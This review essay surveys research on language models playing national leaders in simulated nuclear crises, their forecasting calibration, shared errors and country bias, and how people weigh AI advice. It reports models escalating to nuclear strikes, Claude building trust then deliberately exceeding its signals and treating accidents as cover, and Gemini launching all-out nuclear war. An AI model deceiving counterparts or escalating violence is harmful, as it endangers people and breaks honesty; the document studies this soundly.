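Researchers have put language models in charge of invented countries to see what they do in a crisis. Most of these simulations measure escalation, meaning how far a model raises the level of threat or violence. Escalation is different from misreading an adversary's intent, because a leader can judge an opponent correctly and still attack, or misjudge one badly and do nothing. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a tournament in February 2026 that is unusually useful because he made the models predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own.

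### Early simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations. The models could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some justified their choices by the need for deterrence or a first strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

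In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Few later simulations have included human experts for comparison.

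Neither result shows how well the models judged their opponents, because a model that attacks because it wrongly expects to be attacked looks just as aggressive as one that attacks for gain.

### A forecast before every move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

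On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next action and rated its own confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a signal (a public statement of what it meant to do) and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a list of 30, which Payne adapted from the escalation ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a number so that he could measure how far a forecast had missed. These are some of the steps:

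| Points | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 | Make formal diplomatic protests |
| 50 | Send small forces across the border |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
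| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

### The size and direction of the errors

Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressively its opponents would act by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude showed almost no bias, with an average overestimate of 6 points.

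When the models underestimated an opponent, GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low by an average of 135 points, Claude's by 172 and Gemini's by 179. But GPT-5.2 made large underestimates more often, with forecasts at least 200 points too low 11 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini and 6 per cent for Claude.

These averages are hard to read as good or bad judgement because the steps on the ladder are uneven. A formal protest and an all-out conventional war are 97 points apart, the same as GPT-5.2's average error, while two neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points of the action, so a forecast of a diplomatic protest would qualify even if the opponent sent troops across the border.

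Some models also faced easier opponents than others. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from the game against its own copy, in which neither side ever went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. If it missed by 30 points on average in that easy game, its average error in the others was about 124 points. Gemini's large errors are harder to attribute to difficult opponents, because it mostly had to predict Claude and GPT-5.2, whose actions matched their signals more than 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's own actions, which its opponents had to predict, matched its signals only half the time.

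Payne does not compare the forecasts with those of human players or with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. The errors can therefore help readers compare the three models, but not judge whether a human adviser would have done better. Payne also does not report how often the models' high-confidence forecasts were right, so the tournament does not measure overconfidence.

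### Seeing one's own restraint in an opponent

Claude built up trust and then exploited it. When its actions were below 200 points, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 points, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 noticed the gap but misjudged the reason for it. In a game without a deadline, it wrote that Claude's behaviour showed "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either failed to foresee how its moves would look or could not control its escalation. In another game, it suggested that Claude might be overestimating how much its nuclear signals achieved.

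GPT-5.2 generally did what it said and avoided escalation when it had no deadline. Payne concludes that it projected these values onto Claude and so mistook a deliberate strategy for a blunder. This projection, a form of mirror-imaging, would also explain why GPT-5.2 kept predicting milder moves than its opponents made. Early in one game, it expected a small border incursion, but Claude moved tactical nuclear weapons forward.

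Other evidence from the tournament makes this explanation less certain. In a game with a similar scenario, GPT-5.2 came close to the truth when it wrote that Claude would use its "discretion to jump rungs when it suits them", so it was able to see Claude's behaviour as deliberate. If models generally assumed that opponents were like themselves, the aggressive ones should also have expected too much aggression. Gemini did, but Claude was about as aggressive on average and its forecasts had almost no bias. A direct test would give several models the same record of an opponent's moves and check whether each model's forecast leaned towards what it would have done itself.

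Some of the apparent insight in the models' assessments came from their instructions. Payne gives an example of a perceptive reading in which GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk. But GPT-5.2 wrote this on the third turn, and its briefing had already described the opposing leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. It would have received the same briefing against any other model. Srivatsan's warning about assumptions that reappear as findings applies here, because a reader who had not seen the briefing could easily think GPT-5.2 had based the description on Gemini's moves.

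### Surprises at the deadline

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it was about to run out of time. The median of its highest action was 175 points in games without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with one. Its opponents had seen it hold back and predicted that it would keep doing so.

Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude interpreted as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, which is 250 points on the game's escalation scale. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, at 850 points, and won. On turn 19 of another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fight an all-out conventional war but that Gemini's larger nuclear arsenal would deter it from going further. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical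 nuclear strikes, 625 points above the forecast.

Both forecasts relied on how the opponent had behaved when it still had time to recover. A forecaster who considered what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by holding back on the last turns would have had good reason to expect a change in its behavior.

The models had sometimes already described the danger in their reasoning. Claude wrote that desperation might override whatever had held GPT-5.2 back. In a third game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. A leader who read only such an adviser's forecast would miss the warning, and one who also read the reasoning might wrongly assume that the forecast had taken the warning into account.

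The deadlines may not have caused the whole change in GPT-5.2's behaviour, because games with deadlines also had different stories, including a plot to overthrow the government and an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

In the scenario about an imminent attack, two models responded differently to the same alarming report. The report said that the opponent was making its final preparations for a nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude noted that its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and it kept its forces back on the first turn. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in another game, decided that its opponent's repeated final warnings were cover for an attack. It launched an all-out nuclear war on turn 4, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 never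 chose such an attack, so Gemini may have started the war because it mistook threats for signs of a planned attack.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level (125 points or higher), the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The model was told of the accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

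The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none clearly did. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent would see both as part of one plan. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne sees this as the same habit of blaming character that contributes to intentionality bias in people.

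But blaming the opponent was sometimes reasonable. Suppose a rival deliberately goes further than it signalled in 60 per cent of its nuclear moves, about as often as Claude did at the higher levels, and accidents affect 10 per cent of nuclear moves. Out of 100 moves, 60 will exceed the signal on purpose and about four more by accident alone, so the chance that a move exceeding the signal was purely an accident is only about 6 per cent. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signals just 5 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 66 per cent.

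An adviser that called every such move deliberate would usually be right about a rival like the first and wrong about one like the second. To show that models have an intentionality bias, researchers would need to check whether they adjust at all for this difference. Payne's examples show that the models overlooked accidents, but not that they did so more often than the evidence justified.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

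Reports on the tournament often say that 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear signalling or the use of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signalling in its headline and to the use of tactical nuclear weapons in a quotation from Payne. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that models fired at least one nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

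*AI Arms and Influence* gives the figure of 95 per cent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use, so the press did not invent the claim about tactical use. Payne (2026) likewise writes in his own summary, *Shall we play a game?*, that tactical weapons were used in almost all the games.

However, the figure for tactical use may be too high. It covers every action of 450 points or more, including two threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950 points. Payne mentions three cases in which such a threat came before any nuclear strike. If these were in separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in only 17 games, or 81 per cent. That would still be a very high rate, especially as no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

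Neither version of the figure shows that the models misread each other. Claude made the most accurate forecasts and reached 450 points in the largest share of its games, 86 per cent. GPT-5.2 was far more restrained when it had no deadline, but it underestimated its opponents. A government that chose the least warlike of these models as its adviser would not have chosen the one best at reading opponents.

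### Why models escalate in these games

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the AI players in their simulation to escalate and were surprised when they did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

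League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' own dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in two ways: it had no fixed goals at first and no list of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effects of these differences. When players aren't limited to a list of moves, someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model does this job, its rulings can escalate the conflict.

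Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and officials mostly keep their doubts private. A model that treated these public statements as accurate might overestimate an adversary's resolve. In Payne's tournament, though, only Gemini clearly overestimated its opponents, so the training texts cannot fully explain how models read an adversary.

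Payne's results suggest that the model and the situation both matter. In the same scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini reached 850 points within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going above 125. But GPT-5.2 went far higher when it had a deadline.

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is a much larger test of what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models what a given country should do, posing each version of each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

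The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. But a model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its turns would still use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length in Payne's tournament. Part of the contrast between the two studies is therefore due to his results being per game and the benchmark's being per answer.

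Jensen and colleagues also found that the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 per cent when advising the United States. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, the rate rose by at most about 8 percentage points, and the rise was significant for only three models. This does not refute League and Dawson, because saying that a country is in danger is not the same as ordering its leader to win. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

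The same model often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted such a model once could mistake one of several possible answers for the one it would give every time.

The benchmark asks models what to do and has no correct answers, so it does not measure how well they read an opponent. The higher rate for North Korea could reflect sensible differences between countries' nuclear doctrines or a caricature of the North Korean government, and the benchmark cannot show which. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) cautions against treating the results as a verdict on any one model.

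### From playing a leader to advising one

A model playing a leader has to choose an action, while an adviser mostly informs someone else's choice. This difference is a strong objection to using the models' nuclear strikes as evidence about advisers. It is a weaker objection to using their forecasts, because a real leader might well ask an adviser to predict the adversary's next move.

But the models were predicting other language models. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may increasingly make decisions together, so the models are worth studying in their own right. Both points can be true. Claude's success in predicting GPT-5.2 is some evidence that it can learn from an opponent's record, but it does not show that Claude could predict a frightened president,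 because a record of past moves does not include the president's private fears.

League and Dawson also found signs that models may reproduce historical events instead of assessing the situation. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

The rules of Payne's tournament also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and the bigger the difference, the more it gained. Threats against cities counted for much less unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. The scoring also gave the models little reason to make concessions, and none of them chose any of the eight on the list.

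These rules also helped determine which forecasts came true. GPT-5.2 wrongly expected restraint in a game that punished it, but the same expectation might have been a better guide to real leaders, who have gone through every crisis since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. A model that learned to predict opponents well in this game might overestimate a real adversary's aggression. Researchers could test the rules' effect by repeating the tournament with League and Dawson's open-ended goals and checking whether GPT-5.2 still underestimated its opponents.

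The small number of games is a further weakness. The models made about 650 forecasts across 21 games, but forecasts from the same game are closely related, since a model that misjudges its opponent on turn 5 will probably do so again on turn 6. The evidence is therefore closer to 21 observations than to 650, and only three of the games with deadlines matched Claude against GPT-5.2. A sample this small can show that a model can seriously misread an opponent, but not how often it would. Matlin likewise accepts such simulations as stress tests that expose failures, but argues that none should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can check.

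*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes informal tests, run in November, of some models released since the tournament. In one dilemma, an enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when it would kill Americans, in 21 when it would kill people from a fictional country and in 27 when it would kill Chinese people. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so even models released under the same name can behave differently, and results for Claude Sonnet 4 may not hold for either. The dilemma states what the enemy is about to do, so it tests whose lives a model protects, not how it reads an adversary.

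## Tests of models' calibration, inherited bias and uniformity

Payne's tournament had no human players, and it could not show whether the models' confidence in their forecasts was justified. Other researchers have compared models with people in the same experiments, or scored models' forecasts against real events. Their results bear on whether an AI adviser would correct a leader's mistakes or share them, and whether a second AI adviser would add anything to the first.

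### Human biases in simulated advisers

Zhu and colleagues gave Kertzer's three tasks on hawkish bias to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To have the model imitate a human participant, they gave it a respondent's survey answers and a short description of that person's outlook. For the group tasks, they created simulated groups based on the original human ones, using one copy of GPT-4o per member. In each round, every copy read the discussion so far and either added a message or passed. At the end, each copy answered privately. The group's decision was the median answer or, in groups with a leader, the leader's answer.

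When participants answered alone, the simulated results matched the human ones in all three tasks. Describing the epidemic in lives lost made both people and the model more willing to gamble, and deaths in a military incident made both more likely to see it as deliberate. Whether an adversary had written the proposal made no statistically significant difference to either. In groups, the human and simulated effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons, but Zhu and colleagues counted only four matches when they also considered statistical significance.

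Zhu and colleagues also ran the individual tasks without giving the model a survey respondent's profile to imitate, which is probably closer to how an official would use an AI adviser. The model still showed the first two effects, and its assessment of the proposal now depended significantly on who had written it.

Deaths significantly affected judgements of intent in the human peer groups but not in the simulated ones. In a transcript that Zhu and colleagues present as representative, five simulated advisers of equal rank discussed a fatal sinking. They first named mechanical failure and accident as possible causes, then agreed to gather intelligence and consult allies before drawing conclusions. They acknowledged the deaths but treated them as weak evidence of intent. Most ended by calling hostile intent "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and one declined to give a probability.

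The simulated advisers' caution may be a response to the scenario's wording rather than a correction of intentionality bias. The scenario contained the phrase "without further information", which the advisers repeatedly cited as a reason for caution. An official who left that phrase out of a briefing might get a more suspicious answer about the same ship. The advisers also could not know whether the sinking was an accident, and their calm would have been a mistake if it had been an attack.

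A model can show the same bias as people when an experiment compares two versions of a story, even if its estimates differ from theirs on average. Suppose people put the chance of hostile intent behind a sinking at 50 per cent when nobody dies and 60 per cent when the crew drowns, while a model puts it at 20 and 25 per cent. Deaths raise both estimates, so both show the bias. But the model's estimates are much lower, and a leader who consulted it after a fatal sinking would be given a figure of 25 per cent instead of 60. Whether that helps depends on how often such sinkings are really attacks, which the experiment does not measure.

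Zhu and colleagues found signs of such a gap. Adding personal profiles made the model's answers on the military incident about as varied as people's, but moved their overall distribution further from the human one. In three of the six group comparisons, the human and simulated effects also differed significantly in size. The model also didn't predict which kinds of people would be most swayed. GPT-4o is now an old model. Its answers to the epidemic problem could also partly reflect memory of the famous result, since the problem has been in textbooks for decades.

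### How well stated probabilities match events

Researchers can test calibration only on questions with clear answers. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, in nine fields including finance, politics and geopolitics. The models could search only material published before that date. Wang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into bands of probability and compared the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. If events given an 80 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.10. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band, is the *expected calibration error*.

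Calibration error was 0.058 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate overall. A leader who compared them only on accuracy would not learn that GPT-6 Astra's probabilities can be taken more literally. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports errors of about 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and a higher error for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6 Astra's error is close to the superforecasters' range, but it was measured on different questions.

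GPT-6 Astra's Brier score works out at about 0.17, while the officials in Friedman's surveys averaged 0.28 (lower is better). The scores are only loosely comparable, because the officials answered different questions, quickly and without looking anything up. Still, the model did much better than it would have by answering 50 per cent every time, while the officials did worse than they would have by doing so.

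Searching for information made every model more accurate overall, but on geopolitical questions it helped little or made them less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because news coverage of an unresolved dispute consists largely of commentary and rival predictions. They also found cases in which models gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement, and intelligence files in a crisis contain many rumours and official statements. Their calibration figures cover all nine fields together, so the figure of 0.058 may not hold for geopolitics alone.

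The forecasting website Metaculus has compared bots with skilled people since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. A 20-point lead means roughly that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 70 per cent probability, the bots gave it 57 per cent, while with a 0.26-point lead the bots gave it 69.8 per cent.

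A second comparison is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their estimates. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

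Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the market price it had been given.

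Copying human forecasts cannot explain all of the models' progress. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, and the best models still did about as well as the market on the 54 questions that had a market price. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also allowed the professionals to discuss each question, which partly answers Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. On public questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now roughly as good as skilled human forecasters.

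Some of that calibration comes from corrections applied afterwards. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result statistically and keep it within set limits. A bot capped at 95 per cent, for example, cannot make an overconfident forecast of 99 per cent. An official who types a question into an ordinary chatbot gets no such adjustment. There is also no obvious way to build one for judgements of intent, because the developer would need many past judgements with known answers.

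### Forecasting an attack and judging an intention

The forecasting questions closest to crisis judgement are about what a government will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer about fifty questions a season, such as "Will the US attack Iran?" In one recent cup, people took the top two places and an AI system came third.

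A perfectly calibrated forecast of attacks can still mislead a leader about an adversary's intent. Suppose an adversary decides to attack in 30 of 100 standoffs, but firm warnings change its mind in 15 of those 30. A forecaster who gives a 15 per cent chance of attack every time is perfectly calibrated. But a leader who reads this as the chance that the adversary wants to attack will underestimate that chance by half, and may drop the warnings that were deterring it. The leader needs to know what the adversary would do under each possible policy, but only one will be tried.

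Secrecy makes a crisis even less like a forecasting tournament. The evidence for most tournament questions is public and few people have a reason to deceive the forecaster, whereas a government planning an attack has strong reasons to do so. No market price summarises what its inner circle has decided, so a system that forecasts well by following market prices would have none to follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to vague ones whose answers people can dispute. Questions about what a foreign leader "really intends" are often vague in this way.

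Average scores can also hide a failure to foresee surprises, as in the earlier example of familiar and unprecedented crises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives those base rates has a Brier score of about 0.149, and perfect foresight about the rare events improves it only to 0.125.

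These results support a modest use of AI in a crisis. A well-calibrated system can estimate how often comparable standoffs have led to fighting and how likely a shipment or summit is to happen on time. Such estimates narrow the range of plausible intentions but don't show which one is behind the adversary's moves. A good record of forecasting elections and interest rates is only weak evidence that a model can identify that intention.

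### When several models make the same mistake

Consulting several models may not catch one model's mistakes, because the others may make similar ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 resolved forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave almost like a single model.

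A correlation of 0.77 is compatible with models that think alike, but it doesn't prove that they do. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who know nothing could each toss a coin to decide whether to answer 30 or 70 per cent. If half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, because both answers would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The human range also comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions.

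All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Friedman's officials similarly leaned towards whatever the question proposed. A leader who asks three chatbots whether an attack is coming could get three estimates that are too high for the same reason and that seem to confirm the leader's own.

Multiple-choice tests give clearer evidence of uniformity, because models that err could choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but correct answers were often outvoted. Law exams include wrong answers designed to mislead, much as deceptive adversaries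 plant false evidence, though questions about an adversary's intentions often lack the settled answers that exam questions have.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. If that still holds, a government that buys the best model from each company may get less variety than it expects.

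Agreement between two AI tools is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each tool is right 80 per cent of the time about whether an adversary is bluffing. If their errors are independent, they are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. But if the second tool is also wrong in three-quarters of the cases where the first is wrong, they are right only 83 per cent of the time when they agree, barely better than one tool alone.

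Consulting a few good systems can still help. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the two best bots together did better than the best one alone, that teams of up to ten did about equally well, and that larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, according to Wilson. Weak bots probably account for much of that gap, so the result is as much a reason to worry about the bots' quality as about their shared errors.

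A different kind of source may be more useful than another model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than prices on heavily traded prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so it must have contributed something the traders had missed. The equivalent in a crisis would be a model that has read different reports, or an analyst who has never seen the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that the public consensus was itself mistaken on some of the questions that all their models got wrong. For example, every public forecast of one film's opening weekend was too high, and searching only led the models back to those forecasts.

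A leader could also ask one model to play several advisers with different outlooks. Zhu and colleagues' results with simulated groups suggest that the range of views would depend on the question. On the epidemic task, simulated members disagreed more than people did. On the intent behind a military incident, their final answers varied only about half as much as people's. This second comparison covers just 133 of 495 eligible pairs of groups because many simulated members gave no usable answer. A panel of simulated advisers could therefore agree too readily about an adversary's intentions.

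### The same act by different countries

Models may also share a view of particular countries. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country's forces commit an illegal act against another, then swapped only the two countries' names. They gave both versions to seven models that anyone can download and run, from developers in the United States, Europe and China. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally it treated the two countries.

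Even with invented countries, the two answers always differed somewhat. But every model was less even-handed towards real rivals than towards invented or friendly pairs, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The additional differences were mostly in loaded wording, how serious the harm sounded and how the model assigned responsibility. China and Taiwan received the least equal treatment on average, followed by Russia and Ukraine. Some of the unequal treatment came from refusals to engage. In 22 per cent of the pairs involving real rivals, one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected the scenario as false for one country but not the other.

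The answers tended to favour Ukraine over Russia, Israel over Iran, South Korea over North Korea and the United States over China. The scoring model's own bias may have contributed to this. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the scoring model, the share of one-sided pairs that favoured the United States over China fell from 79 to 54 per cent, which is close to even. The lean towards Ukraine shrank much less.

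Treating countries differently is a clear fault in a legal analysis, since the same act should break the same law whoever commits it, but it is not always a fault in a judgement of intent. A government that has invaded its neighbours before gives more reason for suspicion when it masses troops, and an adviser that disregarded this would be ignoring evidence. But if a model describes an ambiguous act in harsher words because of who did it, and a leader who already knows the country's record takes the wording as a new sign of hostility, the leader counts that record twice, as happened with the reports in the earlier example.

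Telling the models the user's nationality often changed their answers, but rarely in a consistent direction. Only one of the seven models leaned significantly towards the user's country, and the effect was small. On this evidence, sycophancy towards a user's country is a smaller problem than a model's existing bias about the adversary.

The language in which models are questioned also affects their answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. One pair of statements concerned whether Russia invaded mainly out of concern for its security or to dominate Ukraine. In every language, the models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements than with the pro-Russian ones. The margin was 70 points out of 100 in Ukrainian,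 45 in Russian, 43 in Mandarin and 27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

The margins tended to be wider in the languages of countries that have given Ukraine more aid relative to their size. Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda has entered the models' training text, but did not trace any. Automatic translation could explain some of the variation, particularly in languages with little written text. The scores combine ten topics, so they measure how the models assess the war as a whole rather than how they read Russia's motives in particular.

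If the pattern extends to new crises, two allied governments could ask the same model the same question, each in its own language, and get different impressions of the adversary. Each might think it had consulted a neutral source. Switching to another company's model would not help much, because all three models ranked the countries in a broadly similar order. Biases in what models recommend are less uniform. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that biases for and against particular countries were not consistent across model families, so a second model's recommendations could at least reveal that the first one's advice depended on who built it. A leader's staff can make a similar check with a single model by asking the question again in the adversary's language, or with the two countries' names swapped. If the answer changes, part of it came from the wording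 or the names and not from the reports.

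## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

A well-calibrated forecast helps a leader only if the leader gives it the right weight. Experimenters usually study how people weigh a machine's advice by having them answer a question alone, showing them the machine's answer, and letting them revise their own. People show automation bias when they abandon a right answer for the machine's wrong one. If they keep a wrong answer after seeing the machine's right one, the reason may be algorithm aversion or just confidence in their own judgment.

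### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried this using a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft, with ten seconds for each of the first five and seven for each of the rest. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from a teammate. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomised whether each recommendation was correct.

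Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. Their readiness to switch depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with quiz questions and questions about experience and familiarity. The chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds in government, an official who has used a chatbot for a few months may defer to it more than a colleague who has never used one.

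More skilled participants also switched less often. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This was sensible, because the practice rounds had shown them how good they were. Leaders rarely get such feedback, and Friedman's officials were overconfident, so a leader's self-confidence is a poor guide to when to overrule a machine.

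A switch can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the switches that affected accuracy were improvements about half the time for those with the least background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them choose when to follow its advice, as well as how often.

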